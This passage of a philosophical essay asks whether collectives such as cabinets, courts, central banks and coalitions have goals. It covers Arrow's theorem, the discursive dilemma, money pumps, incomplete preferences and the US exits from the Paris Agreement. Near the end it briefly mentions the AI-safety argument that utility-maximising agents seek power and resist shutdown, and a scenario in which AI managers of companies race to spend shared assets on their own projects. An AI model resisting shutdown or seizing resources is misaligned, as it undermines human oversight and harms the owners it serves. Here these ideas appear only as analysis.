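- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that members might hold, as long as each member's judgments meet the three standards.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which view.
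- *Systematicity*: the procedure treats all propositions alike, and the collective judgment on each depends only on what members think about that one.

The three judges are enough to show why. Two of them accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that it is *not* the case that there was both. By anonymity and systematicity, the court has to treat these three propositions in the same way, because each has two supporters. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and then it has to accept that there was a contract, which it has just declined to do. (For a larger court with an odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs who disagree about everything. With an even number, the judges can divide equally over whether there was both a contract and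 a breach, and then the court has to accept both answers or neither.)

List and Pettit admit that systematicity is a demanding condition. A court might well think that liability differs from the other two questions, since its answer is supposed to follow from theirs.

### Ways out and their prices

Any group that wants consistent judgments has to give something up. It can drop universal domain and rely on its members' views being fairly similar. This works best when the options lie on a line, as interest rates do. A central banker who most wants a rise will normally prefer holding the rate to cutting it, and one who most wants a cut will normally prefer holding to raising. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Nobody then ranks the middle one of any three options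 last, whereas in a cycle like the ministers' every option is somebody's last choice. Black showed that single-peaked preferences always produce a Condorcet winner. With an odd number of voters, it is the median voter's favourite.

List found a similar condition for judgments. Majority voting produces consistent judgments if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The three judges can't be lined up this way. If Judge 1 stands in the middle, the votes on contract and breach divide as required, but Judge 1, the only one who thinks the defendant is liable, stands between the two who disagree. If Judge 1 stands at an end, either the contract vote or the breach vote doesn't divide as required.

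The group's consistency then depends on luck. Some political theorists hope that discussion will bring members' views into line, but Ingham (2013) finds neither a good theoretical reason nor solid evidence to believe this. Many decisions also involve options that can't be placed on a single line. Two budgets, for example, can differ in taxes, borrowing and what the money buys. Barbaro and Kurella explain that with several dimensions, a Condorcet winner exists only if voters' preferences balance one another in a way that is very unlikely in a large electorate. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without that balance, a cycle can extend across all the options.

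A group can also give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them, as the court does if it votes only on contract and breach. This always gives consistent judgments, provided the premises are logically independent. But it can force a conclusion on people who reject it. List and Pettit describe three employees who co-own a company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore gets a majority, and the employees forgo the pay rise even though each of them thinks they should keep it.

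They also have to agree on what counts as a premise. Someone who is surer that the pay cut is a bad idea than that the danger is serious could reason backwards from the conclusion. The party with the unaffordable policies could treat its earlier decisions as premises. But its policy on public spending would then depend on which question came up first, much as the cabinet's decision depended on who wrote the agenda.

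Giving up anonymity is simpler. If one person's judgments always count as the group's, the group is as consistent as that person. List and Pettit think companies do something like this when they rely on directors to keep policy coherent, subject to a shareholder revolt. A milder version lets someone decide only when the votes conflict. Besides treating members unequally, giving up anonymity makes it harder to show that the group has a goal of its own, because the more a single person settles, the more natural it becomes to say that the goal is just that person's.

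Finally, a group can give up completeness and have no view on some questions. If there are *k* questions, the group will be consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. With three questions, that means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from each accepted proposition, and there are at most three of these, so at least one member agrees with them all. Since that member is consistent, so is the group. The three judges would have to be unanimous, and they aren't unanimous about anything, so the court would have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. List and Pettit think that a group like this would usually be unable to get anything done. In many cases it would still end up doing something, because a court that can't decide whether to order payment hasn't ordered it, and a committee that can't agree on a new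 interest rate is left with the old one.

Another way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use more information than rankings. According to The New York Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen responded mainly by bringing back comparisons between one person's well-being and another's. If Cleo would gain enormously from more defence spending and the other two barely care, we could break the cycle in Cleo's favour. Denis points out that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough, because Sen showed that the theorem still holds unless we can compare one person's feelings with another's. Such comparisons are hard to make, and if ministers knew that stronger feelings counted for more, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

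### Should anyone expect a collective to be consistent?

James Buchanan thought Arrow was asking for something that made no sense. In a 1954 article that Denis quotes, he objected that calling a social group rational or irrational implies "the imputation to that group of an organic existence" apart from its members. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock repeated the objection in 1962 in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book that is available on Econlib. They wrote that unless we accept some organic idea of society, it is hard to see why group decisions should be directed at any goal. They held that group decisions are just the results of applying an agreed rule to people's separate choices, and that there is no reason to expect those results to show any order or to think it would be desirable if they did.

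Arrow replied in the 1963 edition of his book that Buchanan had misunderstood him. He had used "collective rationality" to mean only that a society's choices "were so interrelated as to satisfy the definition of an ordering". He added that Buchanan and Tullock themselves put great stress on choosing a constitution. Denis takes this to mean that Buchanan and Tullock were also judging methods of social choice, because a constitution restricts which methods count as legitimate.

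Arrow seems to be right about this. A football league table is an ordering. If Leeds is above Hull and Hull is above Derby, Leeds is above Derby, but nobody infers from this that the league has an organic existence. Arrow also applied his theorem to markets, which he treated as another way of combining people's tastes into a social choice. Buchanan objected that markets don't make collective decisions. But if Arrow's "social choice" includes a market's allocation of wheat, the term doesn't imply that somebody makes the choice.

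That doesn't explain why a group should want its decisions to form an ordering. Buchanan thought cycles could be useful because they keep majority decisions provisional. When Ben loses the vote on hospitals, he can join another majority, so nobody loses for ever. Barbaro and Kurella mention later writers who also think cycles protect minorities. Denis objects that Arrow's ordering only ranks the currently available options and leaves people free to rank them differently later. This is true, but it doesn't quite answer Buchanan, who worried about a majority with no reason to change its mind.

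List and Pettit offer a better reason to want consistency. Groups have to carry out their decisions and explain them to members and outsiders. The party that promised lower taxes, more defence spending and no cuts elsewhere will have to break a promise once in office. Its members can want to avoid this without believing the party is an organism.

Buchanan and Tullock have a stronger case when they say that there is no reason to *expect* order. Arrow's theorem supports them, since it shows that fair-looking procedures don't produce order automatically. But people who run a group can notice when its decisions conflict and do something about it, so order need not be rare. Buchanan and Tullock also allowed that collective action could be called rational when it serves goals that members widely share and the members accept some way of settling conflicts between those goals. They thought this of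 little use for politics, where people want different things. But it fits the Federal Reserve's committee rather well, since its members unanimously reaffirmed their statement of goals and settle their disagreements by voting. So even on Buchanan and Tullock's terms, a group's decisions can serve a goal without any organic idea of society, though they would presumably add that the goal belongs to the members.

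### How often cycles happen

If everyone's preferences were random, cycles would be fairly common. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) finds that with three options and a very large electorate, there is a 1 in 16 chance of having no Condorcet winner if every possible tally of rankings is equally likely.

Cycles are much rarer in real electorates. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, in which 424,413 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted the ratings into rankings and compared the options two at a time. Only the Peruvian presidential election of 2011 showed a cycle without a Condorcet winner, and that one disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also looked for cycles lower down the rankings and found five among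 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted ranked ballots instead of survey answers.

| Votes | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | about 26% |

The internet polls are the exception, but many were tiny. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 voters choosing among nine options. In polls this small, two options will often tie, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found no outright Condorcet winner in 14 per cent of its cases, which include sports results and rankings of cities as well as political elections. In more than half of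 these cases without a winner, some option tied at least one two-way comparison but lost none.

Both American exceptions were real cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, Yusra Arab would have beaten Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon would have beaten Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah would have beaten Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat. The other cycle, in a 2022 Oakland school board election, had margins of 299, 557 and 46 votes.

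Cycles are rare in elections mainly because voters tend to think about parties in similar ways. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rated a party lower the further they placed it from themselves on a left-right scale, so a party in the middle is seldom anyone's last choice. In the Dutch survey of 2017, three parties were almost level. The centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. A cycle would still have required more people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5 per cent of the sample had that ranking. Most changes in the sample that reversed one of these results would have widened the margin in the other.

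This is good news for elections, but governments spend most of their time choosing policies, which don't always fit on a left-right scale. The political scientist William Riker argued that cycles changed the course of American history. His best-known case is a 1956 bill to pay for building schools. The House of Representatives amended it to deny money to segregated schools, then voted down the amended bill. If a majority would have passed the original bill, there was a cycle: the House preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended one, and the original to no bill.

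We can't tell from these two votes whether the House preferred the original bill to nothing. We also can't assume that members voted for what they wanted, since someone who opposes a bill may support an amendment to sink the bill. Riker had to fill such gaps with his own interpretation, and Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) argues that he repeatedly got it wrong. One of Riker's cases was the constitutional amendment to let voters elect senators directly, which failed in the Senate early in 1911. Mackie finds eleven errors in Riker's account and concludes that neither version of the amendment had enough votes. The Senate passed it later that year, after new senators had arrived. On the Wilmot Proviso, an 1840s proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico, Mackie says Riker misread the record of a vote, and that there was no cycle on a correct reading. Mackie also disputes Riker's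 account of the school bill. In a chapter called *Other cycles debunked*, he goes through every other developed claim of a cycle that he could find in the literature, including one about a choice between sales, income and excise taxes in 1932.

Not everyone accepts this. Hinich (2005), reviewing the book, calls Mackie's treatment of the social choice theorists "excessively argumentative", and Ingham thinks Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker, though he also thinks Riker drew the wrong lesson from cycles. Mackie may have shown that the famous examples are weak without showing that cycles in Congress are rare. Legislatures seldom vote on every pair of options, so most cycles would leave no trace in the record. But Riker's supporters can't cite votes that were never held as evidence of cycles. The election figures are much stronger evidence than anything either side has about Congress.

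### Cycles and goals

Even a genuine cycle in a group's preferences needn't count against its having a goal. Suppose all the members of a central bank's committee want to bring inflation down, and their options are a small rise in interest rates now, a larger one next month, and selling bonds. Majority preferences among the three methods could form a cycle while every member ranks doing nothing last. The order of voting would then decide which method the committee used, but it would still act against inflation. If inflation rose again, the committee would act again, perhaps by another method. It would therefore show the plasticity and persistence that mark goal seeking on a non-mentalistic account.

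The cabinet with the spare money is different, because its cycle is about how to spend the money. If it has money to spend each year and the order of voting changes, it might pay for hospitals one year, defence the next and a tax cut after that. None of these would be a good candidate for the cabinet's goal, although it might still have a further goal, such as winning the next election. If it also closed the hospitals it had just opened, we would have real evidence that it wasn't seeking better hospitals, but that evidence would come from the cabinet undoing its own work, not from a single inconsistent set of votes.

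The judges' case raises a slightly different problem, which is that a body with a clear aim may still be unable to work out what to do if it accepts contradictory things about the world. The court can deal with this by adopting a rule about which votes count, and some philosophers think that such a rule helps to make a group an agent in its own right. Without a rule, we couldn't use what the court accepts to predict whether the defendant would have to pay, though we might still be right that the court was trying to apply the law.

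Consistent decisions don't prove much either. The league table is consistent but has no goal, and a committee that always follows its chairman is consistent if the chairman is. People sometimes have inconsistent preferences too. Buchanan and Tullock noted in 1962 that some experiments seemed to show individuals failing to rank options consistently. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome may have trouble choosing a destination, but they are still trying to go on holiday.

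## Which coherence conditions do collectives break, and does it matter?

Economists usually model an agent as something that maximises expected utility, which is a higher standard than plasticity and persistence. One reason to expect anything to meet this standard is a *coherence theorem*, a proof that any chooser whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function. If governments' preferences break those conditions, someone might conclude that governments have no real goals.

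The best-known theorem of this kind, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists its four conditions, which are roughly these:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a chooser who likes hospitals at least as much as a tax cut, and a tax cut at least as much as defence, likes hospitals at least as much as defence.
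- *Continuity*: tiny changes in probability don't cause sudden reversals. If the tax cut is the chooser's second choice out of three, a gamble between the first and third choices beats it when the odds are good enough and loses to it when they are bad enough.
- *Independence*: a chooser who prefers hospitals to a tax cut also prefers a 60 per cent chance of hospitals to a 60 per cent chance of a tax cut, if the other 40 per cent brings the same thing in both cases.

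If a chooser meets all four, there is a utility function such that the chooser likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M if and only if

L₁u₁ + L₂u₂ + … ≥ M₁u₁ + M₂u₂ + …

Here L₁ is the probability L gives to the first outcome, u₁ is the number the function assigns to that outcome, and so on. The scale is arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling every number or adding 10 to each changes nothing. The theorem also holds in reverse, so no such function fits a chooser who breaks any of the conditions.

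A collective can break a condition even if every member meets all four, and which one it breaks depends on how it decides. Suppose a cabinet with an odd number of ministers votes by majority, and no minister is indifferent between the options. The cabinet can compare any two options, because one of them always gets more votes. It also satisfies independence, because a minister who prefers hospitals to a tax cut will prefer the 60 per cent chance of hospitals too, so the vote is the same. Continuity holds because a small enough change in the odds won't change anybody's vote. Only transitivity can fail, as it does in Condorcet's cycle. If every minister has a veto instead, transitivity holds, because if everyone prefers A to B and B to C, everyone prefers A to C, but completeness fails whenever the ministers disagree.

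### Paying to go round in circles

The usual argument against cycles is the money pump. Majorities of the three ministers prefer hospitals to the tax cut, the tax cut to defence, and defence to hospitals. Suppose they have set aside 100 million dollars for hospitals, and a consultant charges 1 million each time they change the plan. Defence beats hospitals, so the ministers pay 1 million and have 99 million for defence. The tax cut beats defence, so they pay again and have 98 million for a tax cut. Hospitals beat the tax cut, so they pay a third time and are back to hospitals with 97 million. The same majorities would then support going through the three changes again.

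The ministers could avoid this by looking ahead. Suppose they know that the consultant will make exactly these three offers and will leave if they refuse one. They know they would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would mean ending up with hospitals. A majority prefers defence to hospitals, so they would refuse the second offer and end up with defence, having paid only 1 million for a change that a majority wanted.

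Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this objection to the standard pump but describes another that works on people who look ahead. In the cabinet's case, the consultant would first offer to go away for 1 million. If the ministers refuse, they have to vote on replacing hospitals with the tax cut, and if they reject that, on replacing hospitals with defence. They know that defence would win the last vote, so rejecting the tax cut means getting defence. Since a majority prefers the tax cut to defence, the tax cut would pass if they refused to pay the consultant. But a majority prefers hospitals to the tax cut, even at a cost of 1 million, so the cabinet pays, even though it could have kept its hospitals for free by voting against the payment, the tax cut and defence.

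Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are irrational because in *some* possible situation they would make a person pay for what they could have kept for free. He doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a money pump, but he thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. That is reasonable as a claim about rationality, but what will happen to an actual cabinet depends heavily on whether anyone can run the pump. The consultant would have to control the agenda, and the ministers would have to keep voting on a question they had already settled. A rule against reopening questions would stop the first pump after one round without making the ministers' preferences any more consistent.

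### A coalition with two vetoes

Vetoes lead to a different kind of incoherence. Suppose that two parties govern together, each can block any change, and they value three transport budgets like this:

| Budget | Road party | Rail party |
|---|---|---|
| A: the current budget | 5 | 5 |
| A+: the same, without a wasteful contract | 6 | 6 |
| B: money moved from roads to railways | 2 | 9 |

The coalition will move from A to A+, since both parties gain. It won't move from A or A+ to B, because the road party objects. If it already has B, it won't move to A or A+, because the rail party objects.

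No single utility function fits this behaviour. The coalition keeps A+ when it could have B, and keeps B when it could have A+, so A+ and B must have equal utility. By the same reasoning, A and B must have equal utility, so A and A+ must too. But the coalition moves from A to A+ and never back, so A+ must have higher utility than A.

Even so, nobody can use the coalition as a money pump. It accepts a change only if neither party loses, so no series of changes can leave either party worse off than when it started. A coalition that tossed a coin whenever its members disagreed might swap A+ for B on one toss and B for A on the next, which would leave both parties a point worse off.

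*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) uses a committee like this to argue that agents needn't have utility functions. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever topping they have. Wentworth argues that a committee whose members must all agree can reproduce *any* acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. The number of members needed depends on the pattern of the preferences, and the transport budgets need two. Something with incomplete preferences needn't contain a real committee, just as a chooser who maximises a utility function needn't have one written down inside.

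Mathematicians handle incomplete preferences similarly. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) replaces the single utility function with a family of them. It also quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

### Do the theorems force a chooser to fill the gaps?

AI safety researchers have often claimed that anything that doesn't maximise expected utility will eventually do something bad by its own standards. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Another cited theorem rules out choices that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they aren't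 theorems, because they rest on assumptions that could be false.

According to Thornley, a chooser's preferences can be incomplete even though it always ends up with one of its two options, because there are two ways of not preferring either. Someone who is *indifferent* between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar, they have a *preferential gap*. By this test the coalition has a gap between A and B, because improving A to A+ doesn't make it willing to give up B.

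Someone with gaps in their preferences can end up worse off if they treat each gap as permission to choose either option. They might swap A+ for B, because they don't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, because they don't prefer B to A, even though they prefer A+ to A. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one has already turned down. Someone following this policy who had swapped A+ for B would refuse A and keep B. The policy never requires them to act against their preferences, assuming that their strict preferences are transitive and that they know in advance what offers are coming.

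Gustafsson thinks such a policy is irrational. He regards A+ as a sunk cost once the chooser has given it up, and holds that only the options still open should affect what they do next. Using this principle and several others, he builds a more elaborate pump in which even a cautious chooser with incomplete preferences would pay for something they could have kept for free.

I think Thornley is right about collectives, whether or not this is good advice for individuals. It may be hard to explain why a person should care about an egg they gave up last week, but a committee keeps minutes, and its members can agree to a rule that they take past decisions into account. The coalition doesn't need the policy, since the vetoes already prevent it from swapping A+ for B.

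### What the vetoes cost

Financial markets are Wentworth's main example of something that is hard to exploit but has no utility function. The trades a market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which an outsider can't work out from prices and total holdings alone.

Nate Soares illustrates this with two traders, Alice and Bob, who both want peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers, and Bob cares more about mushrooms. In a simplified version, Alice ranks bundles of p peppers and m mushrooms by p × p × m, and Bob ranks them by p × m × m. Their market holds 100 of each, and an outsider offers 10 peppers in exchange for 10 of its mushrooms.

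If Alice owns everything, the trade takes her from 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 to 110 × 110 × 90 = 1,089,000, and she accepts. If Bob owns everything, it takes him from 1,000,000 to 110 × 90 × 90 = 891,000, and he refuses. So with the same stock, the market accepts or refuses the same offer depending on who owns that stock. Much the same is true of a legislature, with seats in place of peppers and mushrooms.

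Soares objected that this describes the outcomes badly. If the market has preferences at all, they are about who owns what, so "Alice gains 10 peppers" and "Bob gains 10 peppers" are different outcomes. Distinguishing them removes the apparent inconsistency, but the preferences remain incomplete because neither trader will accept a loss so that the other can gain.

Soares also persuaded Wentworth that incomplete preferences have a disadvantage after all. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that members with vetoes could all do better by signing a contract. In the transport budget example, the road party loses 3 points and the rail party gains 4 when the budget moves from A to B. When it moves from B to A+, the road party gains 4 points and the rail party loses 3. Each party would veto one of these moves, but the two moves together would leave both parties 1 point better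 off.

A party may refuse to give up its veto if the move it opposes is more likely to come up than the move it wants. Suppose the coalition will get one opportunity to change the budget. There is a 20 per cent chance that it will have A and can move to B, and a 40 per cent chance that it will have B and can move to A+. If both parties gave up their vetoes, the rail party would expect to gain 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points and lose 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it wouldn't agree. In Wentworth and Lorell's solution, the road party always gives way, but the rail party gives way only if a coin lands heads. Each move then has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and both parties expect to gain 0.2 points.

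Under this contract, a utility function fits the coalition whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, the coalition ranks A+ above B and B above A. If it lands tails, the coalition still prefers both A+ and B to A, and the function can give A+ and B the same number. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such groups have an incentive to become utility maximisers.

They admit that the argument has limits, since the parties might disagree about which opportunities are likely to arise or how to share the gains. For governments, the biggest problem is probably enforcement, because the road party might refuse when its turn comes to accept a railway budget. Legislators make the same kind of bargain on a smaller scale when they trade votes, but this works best when they expect to need each other again soon.

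### In, out, in, out

Governments also change what they pursue over time. The United States has been in and out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The United States signs the agreement |
| 4 November 2020 | Its first withdrawal takes effect |
| 19 February 2021 | It rejoins |
| 27 January 2025 | It gives notice that it is leaving again |
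| 27 January 2026 | Its second withdrawal takes effect |

The first three dates come from 21st Century Chronicle and the last two from the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the treaty's members. *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that no other country has left the agreement twice. A later notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), records that the United States is also leaving the 1992 climate convention, effective 27 February 2027.

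This doesn't break any of the four conditions, though it looks like a preference cycle. The conditions apply to a chooser's preferences at a single time, and Gustafsson also holds preferences fixed throughout his money pumps. Someone who wanted to live in the country in 2016 and in the city in 2020 has changed their mind, and their preferences may have been consistent on both dates. If they moved house every four years, we might think them foolish, but we would need a further principle about stability to call them incoherent.

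We could also say that there was more than one agent. Barack Obama's administration wanted the United States to be in the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump's wanted it out, and Joe Biden's wanted it in. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he gave notice within a week that the country was leaving again. Each administration acted consistently on this issue, and they used the same offices in turn.

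A third possibility is that the United States had one goal throughout, such as prosperity, and its governments disagreed about whether the agreement served it. Trump called the agreement a "rip off", which sounds more like a complaint about a bad deal than a rejection of prosperity. This explanation may well be true, but almost any reversal can be explained by a goal vague enough to cover both policies. Gustafsson similarly points out that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, any series of choices will count as consistent.

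I think the United States is best described as a succession of agents on climate policy, because that description gives the best predictions. Who will be president is a much better guide to whether the country will be in the agreement in 2030 than what it did in 2016. Other governments seem to reason like this. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman 2026) reports that some people are already considering that the country may return to the talks if a Democrat wins in 2028. For other purposes, it is better to treat the country as a single agent. The Federal Reserve kept its inflation target when its chairman changed, and someone who lends money to the United States expects the next administration to repay it. The United Nations likewise treats the country as one party to its treaties, whoever is in office.

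The country's officials also don't all pursue the same aim at any one time. Trump sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that 18 members of the House of Representatives went there to press for renewed cooperation. This is weak evidence of incoherence, since they had no power to return the country to the agreement. A better example would be one agency spending money to cut emissions while another spent money to raise them.

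Little (2019), in *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, argues that organisations are especially prone to incoherence. A person usually avoids doing two things if they know one will undo the other, but an organisation may do both because different departments decide on them. Its goals can also change quickly as departments and outside interests gain or lose influence. Little gives reasons to expect this difference but doesn't measure it. Some organisations also have steadier goals than many people do. The Federal Reserve, for example, has kept its inflation target since 2012.

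Alternating governments may also suffer the kind of loss that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Suppose each party values its own climate policy at 10, its opponent's at 0 and a permanent compromise at 6. If the parties take equal turns in office, each gets 5 on average, so both would do better with the compromise. But a party in power can have 10 now, and it can't make its successor keep the compromise. Joining a treaty doesn't solve this, since a later president can leave the Paris Agreement with a year's notice.

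### Corporations and ideal agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared corporations with ideal agents. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he claims that corporations don't meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. He also calls what they pursue "pseudo-goals". An executive may pass up a profit for the company out of fear of being personally prosecuted, for example, and an outsider can often see a better strategy than the one the company is following. A company the size of Microsoft that had tried to play Go in 2010 would probably have played little better than its best employee. (Boeing, on the other hand, can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because engineers can work on different parts of it at once.)

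Most of this evidence is about how well corporations pursue their goals, which is different from how consistent their preferences are. A beginner at Go can have consistent preferences and still lose every game. The frightened executive shows that the company isn't only maximising profit, but it might still be consistently balancing profit against its executives' safety. A better example would have been a company that approves a project in one department and pays another department to stop it.

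Yudkowsky is probably still right that corporations don't meet the coherence conditions, since few organisations could compare every possible pair of lotteries. But he adds in the Arbital article that the people who make up corporations don't meet them either. If breaking the conditions meant that a corporation had only pseudo-goals, people would have only pseudo-goals too. So anyone who thinks that people have real goals needs some other reason to deny that corporations do.

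If nothing we know of meets the coherence conditions, perhaps a theory of agency shouldn't start with them. Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 thinking of agents as built from smaller agents with their own goals. On a theory like this, disagreement inside a government wouldn't automatically count against its being an agent, because a person would contain disagreement too. The theory would still have to distinguish an agent made of agents from a crowd of them. Presumably this depends on whether the parts have some way of settling their disagreements and acting on the result. The transport coalition has a rough way of doing this, and the passengers on a bus usually don't.

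### Does competition remove incoherent collectives?

Even if most collectives are incoherent now, competition might eventually leave only coherent ones. Levine suggests that a chooser with cyclic preferences will pay to trade its way round the cycle and end up poorer, so competition may, over time, select for agents that seem to maximise something.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more detailed argument about companies run by AI systems. It proposes that the law create "A-corps", which people would own but AI systems would manage. An AI manager would hold a digital key to the company's assets and could share its powers with other AI systems. If it gave broad powers to a system with different goals, each would hurry to spend the assets on its own projects before the other did. The company would run out of money, and its managers would stop running because they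 couldn't pay for computing power. Eventually, the surviving companies would be those whose managers shared a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues think competition already has this effect on companies run by people.

Nobody has yet tested this argument on A-corps, because they don't exist. It also concerns a weaker kind of coherence than the theorems do. The argument is that managers with conflicting goals will ruin a company if each can spend its money without the others' approval. Two managers who could each veto the other's spending wouldn't ruin it this way, although their joint preferences would be incomplete. Wentworth pointed out in 2019 that competition usually punishes systems for being exploitable, not for making choices that depend on where they started. Passing up gains, as the transport coalition does, is a handicap only if a rival is doing better.

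Governments face much less of this pressure than companies. A company that wastes its money can lose its customers to a competitor, but a government can raise taxes, and most of its citizens can't easily move to another country. There are also only about two hundred states, and they rarely go out of existence, so selection among them is weak.

Governments do face other kinds of selection. States can lose wars, lenders can refuse to lend to them, and governments can close their own agencies. The Interior Department closed the Minerals Management Service after an oil spill and a political scandal, but an agency with perfectly consistent preferences could have had the same trouble if it preferred drilling to safety. Elections often remove governments, but they select for popularity, and they caused the climate reversals by replacing one administration with another. A state at war may be the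 nearest thing to an A-corp, since it might lose the war if two generals each used up ammunition on their own plans.

### When coherence matters

How much coherence a government needs depends on what we want to infer about it:

| Inference | What it requires |
|---|---|
| If inflation rises again, the central bank will act against it | Goal seeking |
| Nobody can drain the cabinet's budget with a cycle of offers | No preference cycles, or a rule against reopening questions |
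| The bank will accept more unemployment to lower inflation this year because it did so last year | A stable ranking of those options |
| The bank will take a risk it has never faced before, because of how it has valued the possible outcomes in the past | All four conditions, at least for those outcomes |
| The next government will keep this one's promise | Stability over time, which none of the four conditions provides |

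A government can break coherence conditions in one area and meet them in another. The central bank's committee might have a clear ranking of interest rates but no settled view on how to regulate banks. We could still use the ranking to predict interest rates.

Writers on AI often go on to infer, as Thornley notes, that an agent that maximises expected utility will try to acquire power and resist being shut down. The common complaint that every government department wants a bigger budget seems to rest on the same thought. But a department can want a bigger budget without maximising anything. It only needs a goal that money would help with, and officials who realise that it would.

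Without completeness, the inference that most often goes wrong is from what a government does to what it prefers. Suppose the transport coalition has budget B, turns down A+ and keeps building railways. An observer might conclude that it values railways more than roads. But if it had started with A+, it would have turned down B, and the observer would have concluded the opposite.

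## Is a collective's goal anything more than its members' goals?

The transport coalition's decisions look odd until we learn what the road party and the rail party each want, which explains them completely. People who hold the shorthand view think all collectives are like this. They can agree that the central bank's committee seeks 2 per cent inflation, but they think the members' wants and actions make this true, and that somebody who knew all of these would have nothing more to learn about the committee.

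Christian List and Philip Pettit disagree. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they argue that some collectives are *group agents*, with beliefs and goals of their own. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions that anything must meet to be an agent:

- *Representation*: it has states that stand for how things are, which are its beliefs.
- *Motivation*: it has states that stand for how it would like things to be, which are its goals or desires.
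- *Action*: it responds to information from its surroundings and acts on them, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

The central bank's committee seems to meet all three conditions. It forecasts inflation, has a target, and changes interest rates when the forecast is too far from the target. But the conditions are easy to meet, and List thinks we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them. The shorthand view can also explain the committee's forecast, which is just the median of the members' own forecasts. To answer that view, List and Pettit need a collective whose attitudes differ from those of its members.

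### A decision that nobody agrees with

In the discursive dilemma, majorities of consistent people accept an inconsistent set of claims. To be consistent, the group then has to hold some view that most of its members reject, and its rules can even give it a view that they *all* reject. *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own* (Roth, 2014) describes three colleagues who have landed in Chicago and are deciding whether to take the train into the city. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. A thinks it is too slow, B thinks it is unsafe and C thinks it isn't scenic enough, but each is happy with it in the other two respects.

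If they vote on the three questions and follow the answers, they will take the train although each of them thinks they shouldn't, just as the employees gave up a pay rise that they all thought they should keep. At that moment the group apparently intends to take the train, but no member does.

The decision still depends entirely on the three of them. List and Pettit claim that we can't infer the group's attitudes from the members' attitudes one proposition at a time. Someone who knew only what each colleague thought about taking the train would expect them to get a taxi. To predict correctly, that person would need to know what the colleagues thought about safety, speed and scenery, and which rule they were using.

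This refutes Quinton's version of the shorthand view, on which a group wants something when all or most of its members do, but not a version that also mentions the rule they decide by. In a passage that List quotes, Virginia Held pointed out in 1970 that an adequate description of an organised group has to include its members' method of deciding as well as a list of the members. A defender of the shorthand view can accept this and say that the group is its members plus a method, and that no further thing wants to take the train. List and Pettit can accept it too, since they think a group consists of nothing but its organised members. So the two sides agree more than they seem to about what exists, but they still disagree about whether the members' attitudes explain everything the group does.

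### What would make an attitude the group's?

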